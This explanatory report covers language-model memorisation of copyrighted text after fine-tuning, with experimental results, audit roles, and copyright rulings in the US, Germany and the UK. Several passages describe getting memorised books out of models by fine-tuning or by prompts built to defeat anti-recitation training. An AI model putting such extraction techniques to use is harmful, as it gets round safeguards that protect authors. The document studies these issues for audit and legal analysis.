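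They calculated several properties of each passage, including how far a standard program could compress it and how well the untuned model already predicted it. They also took one training step on the passage alone, measured how much the loss fell, and then undid the step. They trained a classifier on data from a single earlier tuning run to predict memorisation from these properties, then used it to rank a million new passages by risk.

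The table shows results for Qwen-2.5 1.5B. A passage counts as memorised if the tuned model, given the passage's first 50 tokens, writes the next 50 exactly. The results exclude passages that the model could reproduce before tuning.

| Tuning data | Memorised passages found in the riskiest 1% | Memorised after tuning on all data | After removing a random 10% | After removing the riskiest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
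| FineWeb (web pages) | 99.2% | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% |
| PG-19 (older books) | 85.4% | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0% |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 71.5% | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| The Stack (computer code) | 29.3% | 3.72% | 3.65% | 1.87% |
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 9.0% | 4.87% | 4.54% | 2.90% |

Removing the riskiest passages changed the models' accuracy on five general tests by at most 1.7 points. The method did worst on chatbot conversations, which is unfortunate because many customers tune on them. It ranked only 9.0% of the memorised passages in the top 1%. Part of the reason is that nearly 5% of the passages were memorised, so even a perfect ranking could fit only about a fifth of those into the top 1%. But the classifier was also worse at telling memorised conversations from the others.

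A classifier trained on one model family often worked on another, with an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.96 within the same family. Borkar and colleagues still had to calculate each passage's properties on the model they planned to tune, which requires access to its weights. A customer of a hosted model can't do this, although the provider could offer it as a service. The method also predicts only memorisation of the tuning file, not which books or articles from its earlier training the model will reproduce after tuning.

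### Who can run each check

| Check | Customer of a hosted model | Provider | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare both models on old and new texts | Yes | Yes | Yes, with access to both models |
| Search the tuning file for the target texts | Yes | Yes, if its agreement with the customer allows it | If the customer shares the file |
| Search the original training data | No, unless public | Yes, if it developed the model | If the data are public or the developer shares them |
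| Plant canaries | Yes | In its own test runs | In its own tuning run, or with the customer's help |
| Switch off the provider's filter | No | Yes | If the provider agrees |
| Calculate the exact probability of a passage | Usually not | Yes | If the provider agrees |
| Predict memorisation of the tuning file | No | Yes | With the weights and the file |

If the weights are public, a customer or auditor can run every check in the table except a search of unpublished training data.

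For a hosted model, the provider can run the most powerful checks but has an interest in a reassuring result. An auditor is more independent but usually can't see the token probabilities or the training data. They could divide the work. The auditor would choose the texts and set the thresholds, keeping the list secret until the tuned model was final. The provider would then calculate the probabilities for old and new texts on both models. The auditor could check some of the results by sampling, because a passage with a reported probability of 20% should appear in about 20 of 100 unfiltered outputs.

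## What do copyright courts and regulators ask of safeguards against copying?

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy their work, with exceptions that differ between countries. If a language model has memorised a novel, a court may have to decide whether the model itself is a copy. If it is, a developer could infringe copyright by distributing the model, even if no user extracts any of the novel's text. A court may also have to decide whether refusals and output filters count in the developer's favour. US judges have concentrated on the text that models output to users, while courts in Munich and London have had to decide whether the model itself contains copies.

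### Safeguards and fair use in the United States

US law permits some unlicensed copying as fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. The first factor favors a "transformative" use, which has a new purpose. Safeguards matter mainly for the amount copied and the market effect, because someone who can read a book through a model may not buy a copy.

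The main precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). Google had scanned millions of books and let people search them and read short snippets. An appeals court found this fair even though a user could collect snippets adding up to 16% of a book, because the snippets were usually scattered. The plaintiffs also feared that hackers would steal the scans. Liu and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, point out that the court called Google's security "impressive" and this fear "hypothetical". But the court accepted that even a transformative use could harm the market if it exposed large enough parts of the books.

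Two judges in the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied this reasoning to language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Judge William Alsup assumed, as the authors claimed, that Anthropic's models contained compressed copies of their books and could have recited them almost word for word. He still ruled that the training was fair use. Anthropic had put filtering software between the models and the public, and the authors didn't allege that any user had received an infringing copy. Alsup compared the software to Google's limits on snippets and wrote that the authors could bring a different case if infringing text ever reached users. He ruled against Anthropic over pirated books that it had kept in a permanent library, and the parties later settled.

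Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Meta had trained its Llama models not to output memorised text. Meta's expert used prompts designed to defeat this training and still couldn't get more than 50 tokens from any of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests on the Llama model most prone to recitation. Chhabria considered this far too little text to harm sales, though he accepted that a model able to produce significant portions of the books would threaten their market.

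Fifty tokens is also the usual minimum for researchers to claim extraction, so a court deciding fair use may consider a passage trivial even if it is long enough to convince them that the model memorised it.

Chhabria's ruling was narrow. He thought that training on protected books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because the models could flood the market with competing works, but these plaintiffs had presented almost no evidence that this would happen. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters' win over Ross Intelligence, a former legal-research rival (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). Ross's tool found court opinions and didn't write new text, so the case offers little guidance on safeguards against recitation.

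In the two California cases, Anthropic's filters were outside the model, where a customer's fine-tuning can't remove them, while Meta had put its protection into the weights, which anyone can download and train further. Neither ruling deals with a model that a customer has tuned, but Meta's kind of safeguard is much more vulnerable to fine-tuning.

The US Copyright Office concluded in its May 2025 report on generative AI training that copying whole works should weigh less heavily against a developer that effectively limits the output of protected text. It warned that users could get far more text from some memorised works than Google Books showed. It also thought that copying a model's weights could infringe copyright if the model had memorised substantial protected expression. The report doesn't bind courts, and its call for "adequate safeguards" leaves open whether those safeguards must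 still work after fine-tuning.

### Does the model contain a copy?

The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November 2025 in a case against OpenAI brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had produced song lyrics in reply to simple questions, such as what the chorus of a named song is. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* says that the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. GEMA didn't have to show where in the model they were stored. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" and considered it unnecessary to settle how memorisation works.

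EU law has a list of specific copyright exceptions rather than a general fair use defence. One exception covers text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court applied this exception to the preparation of the training data but not to memorisation in the model. The court treated the lyrics in the model and the lyrics in the answers as separate acts of copying. On this reasoning, a perfect output filter would prevent the infringement in the answers but not the one in the model.

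The court held OpenAI responsible for the answers, rather than the users who typed the prompts, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the models. This reasoning is harder to apply when a customer's fine-tuning has made the copying possible. A court would then have to divide responsibility between the developer that stored the text and the customer. OpenAI's knowledge of the risk might count against it. Bar and Bench, working from a machine translation of the judgment, reports that the court found OpenAI at least negligent because the company had known about memorisation since 2021.

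Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court's view of memorisation stretches the legal meaning of reproduction and undermines the purpose of the text and data mining exception. The judgment came from a court of first instance and was open to appeal.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, which concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It had also dropped its claim about the images users could generate, after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. The court still had to decide whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK.

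The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she found that Stable Diffusion didn't store its training images. She concluded that a model trained on infringing copies isn't itself an infringing copy if it "never contains or stores those copies" (Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*).

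| Case | Did the court treat the model as containing copies? | Copied output in evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* | Yes, by assumption | None alleged | Training was fair use |
| *Kadrey* | It didn't decide | At most 50 tokens | Training was fair use on this evidence |
| *GEMA* | Yes | Song lyrics, from simple prompts | OpenAI infringed copyright |
| *Getty* | No | Claim dropped | The model was not an infringing copy |

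The London and Munich rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because both courts asked whether the model stored the works but had different evidence about different kinds of model. Liu and colleagues infer that the London court might have found infringement if Getty had shown that the weights contained copies. Copyright is territorial, so a developer that trains a model in the US can't usually be sued in Britain for the training. But if the model contains copies, the developer could be sued in each country where it distributes the model, and a US fair use ruling wouldn't protect it there.

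The Court of Appeal may change the English position on whether an AI model is an infringing copy. Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025) reports that the court will consider the question, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previews the 2026 hearing.

The EU's highest court also has a case about generative AI, in which the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court, recommended in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that it decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The rest of his advice concerns articles that Gemini retrieves from the web while answering. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2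 ways* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the two risks as answers that let readers skip the article and retrieval that gets past a paywall. Neither requires the model to have memorised anything. The opinion doesn't bind the court, so EU law on memorised text remains unsettled.

### The argument from fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues argue that their experiments weaken the fair use defence. Their argument has five steps:

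1. Models keep copies of books from their training data.
2. US judges found training fair partly because users couldn't get substantial parts of those books out.
3. Fine-tuning lets users get them out, even for authors whose books aren't in the tuning data.
4. The extracted text could replace the books.
5. Developers have therefore failed to secure their copies, which should count against them under fair use.

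The long passages that fine-tuned models reproduced are good evidence for the first step, at least for well-known books. The second step is a fair reading of both California rulings, although neither judge said how hard a safeguard must be to defeat.

Google Books is an imperfect comparison. A hacker who stole a scan would have a complete, readable book, whereas a fine-tuned model produces passages mixed with invented text. But a hacker has to break into Google's systems, while a customer who fine-tunes a hosted model is using a service the developer sells, which makes it harder for the developer to dismiss the risk as hypothetical.

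The third step holds for individual passages. For example, GPT-4o, fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels, reproduced long stretches of *Between the World and Me* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, a plaintiff in *Kadrey*. Chhabria's finding concerned Llama, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it shows how much the evidence can depend on the model and the method of testing. For most of the tested books, however, long copied passages covered only a small share of the text, so "substantial portions" is an overstatement.

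Liu and colleagues add that a safeguard that once supported fair use might no longer be adequate if someone finds a new way to extract text. This is plausible, since under the fourth factor courts also consider what would happen if the conduct became widespread. But a court would still need evidence of harm to the market, which is a problem for the fourth step.

### Would the fragments replace the book?

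Cooper distinguishes three claims that people often confuse: that a model has memorised a book, that someone can extract the book from the model, and that the extracted text can substitute for the original. Evidence for the first two doesn't establish the third. A user would need the book itself to extract the fragments and put them in order, and Cooper asks why anyone would spend hundreds of dollars on this when the intact book costs much less.

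This answer is convincing for whole books. It also fits a footnote in *Kadrey*, where Chhabria noted that the scattered snippets in Google Books were very different from "a coherent block amounting to 16% of a book". Authors who want to prove substitution would find stronger evidence in Ahmed and colleagues' results, in which some models without customer fine-tuning wrote out long parts of famous novels in order.

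Cooper's answer is weaker for short works. The 394-word span that the tuned GPT-4o reproduced from *Coraline* is a tiny part of the novel, but a span that long could contain all the lyrics of a song or a complete short news report. Chhabria also noted that a small portion can matter if it is the heart of a work. Liu and colleagues tested only books, so their experiments don't show how often tuning would lead a model to reproduce complete short works.

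The cost of extraction also matters less when the dispute is about what the model contains. A court that followed the Munich reasoning could treat one long recited passage as evidence of a stored copy, even if nobody would pay to extract the rest. Cooper accepts that models can be copies of the data they have memorised, but he doesn't know how much this will matter when courts rule on infringement.

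### Who answers for a tuned model under the EU AI Act?

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies putting new general-purpose models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) on the EU market to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. These duties are separate from the question of whether a model infringes copyright, which the Act doesn't decide.

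A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this, met when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ calculations, the amount that normally marks a model as general-purpose. Above the threshold, the company's duties cover only the modification, so it would document its own changes and training data, not the original developer's.

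Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens. A customer who tunes it on 1,600 examples of 500 tokens each uses 800,000 tokens per pass. If computing power grows in proportion to the number of tokens, reaching one third of the original training compute would take about 5 trillion tokens, or about six million times as many.

Almost all customers therefore avoid the duties of a model provider, though they may have other duties under the AI Act for the products they build. The original developer keeps its duties for the model it released. Computing power is a reasonable measure of whether someone has made a substantially new model, but a poor measure of the risk of copying, because a fine-tuning run costing a few hundred dollars can make a model reproduce memorised passages. A customer that publishes those passages is still subject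 to copyright law, whatever its status under the Act.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with outputs more directly. It is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. In its copyright chapter, signatories make two commitments about infringing output:

- **Technical safeguards.** They will take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way.
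- **Terms of use.** They will prohibit infringing uses of the model. For open-source models, they will warn users in the documentation that such uses are prohibited.

These commitments also apply when a signatory supplies its model to another company under a contract. The code doesn't set a maximum length for copied passages or require tests after fine-tuning. A provider that sells fine-tuning could therefore test its safeguards only on the aligned model and argue that they are appropriate. That argument would be weak for a hosted service, because the provider also runs its customers' tuned models and can test and filter their output.
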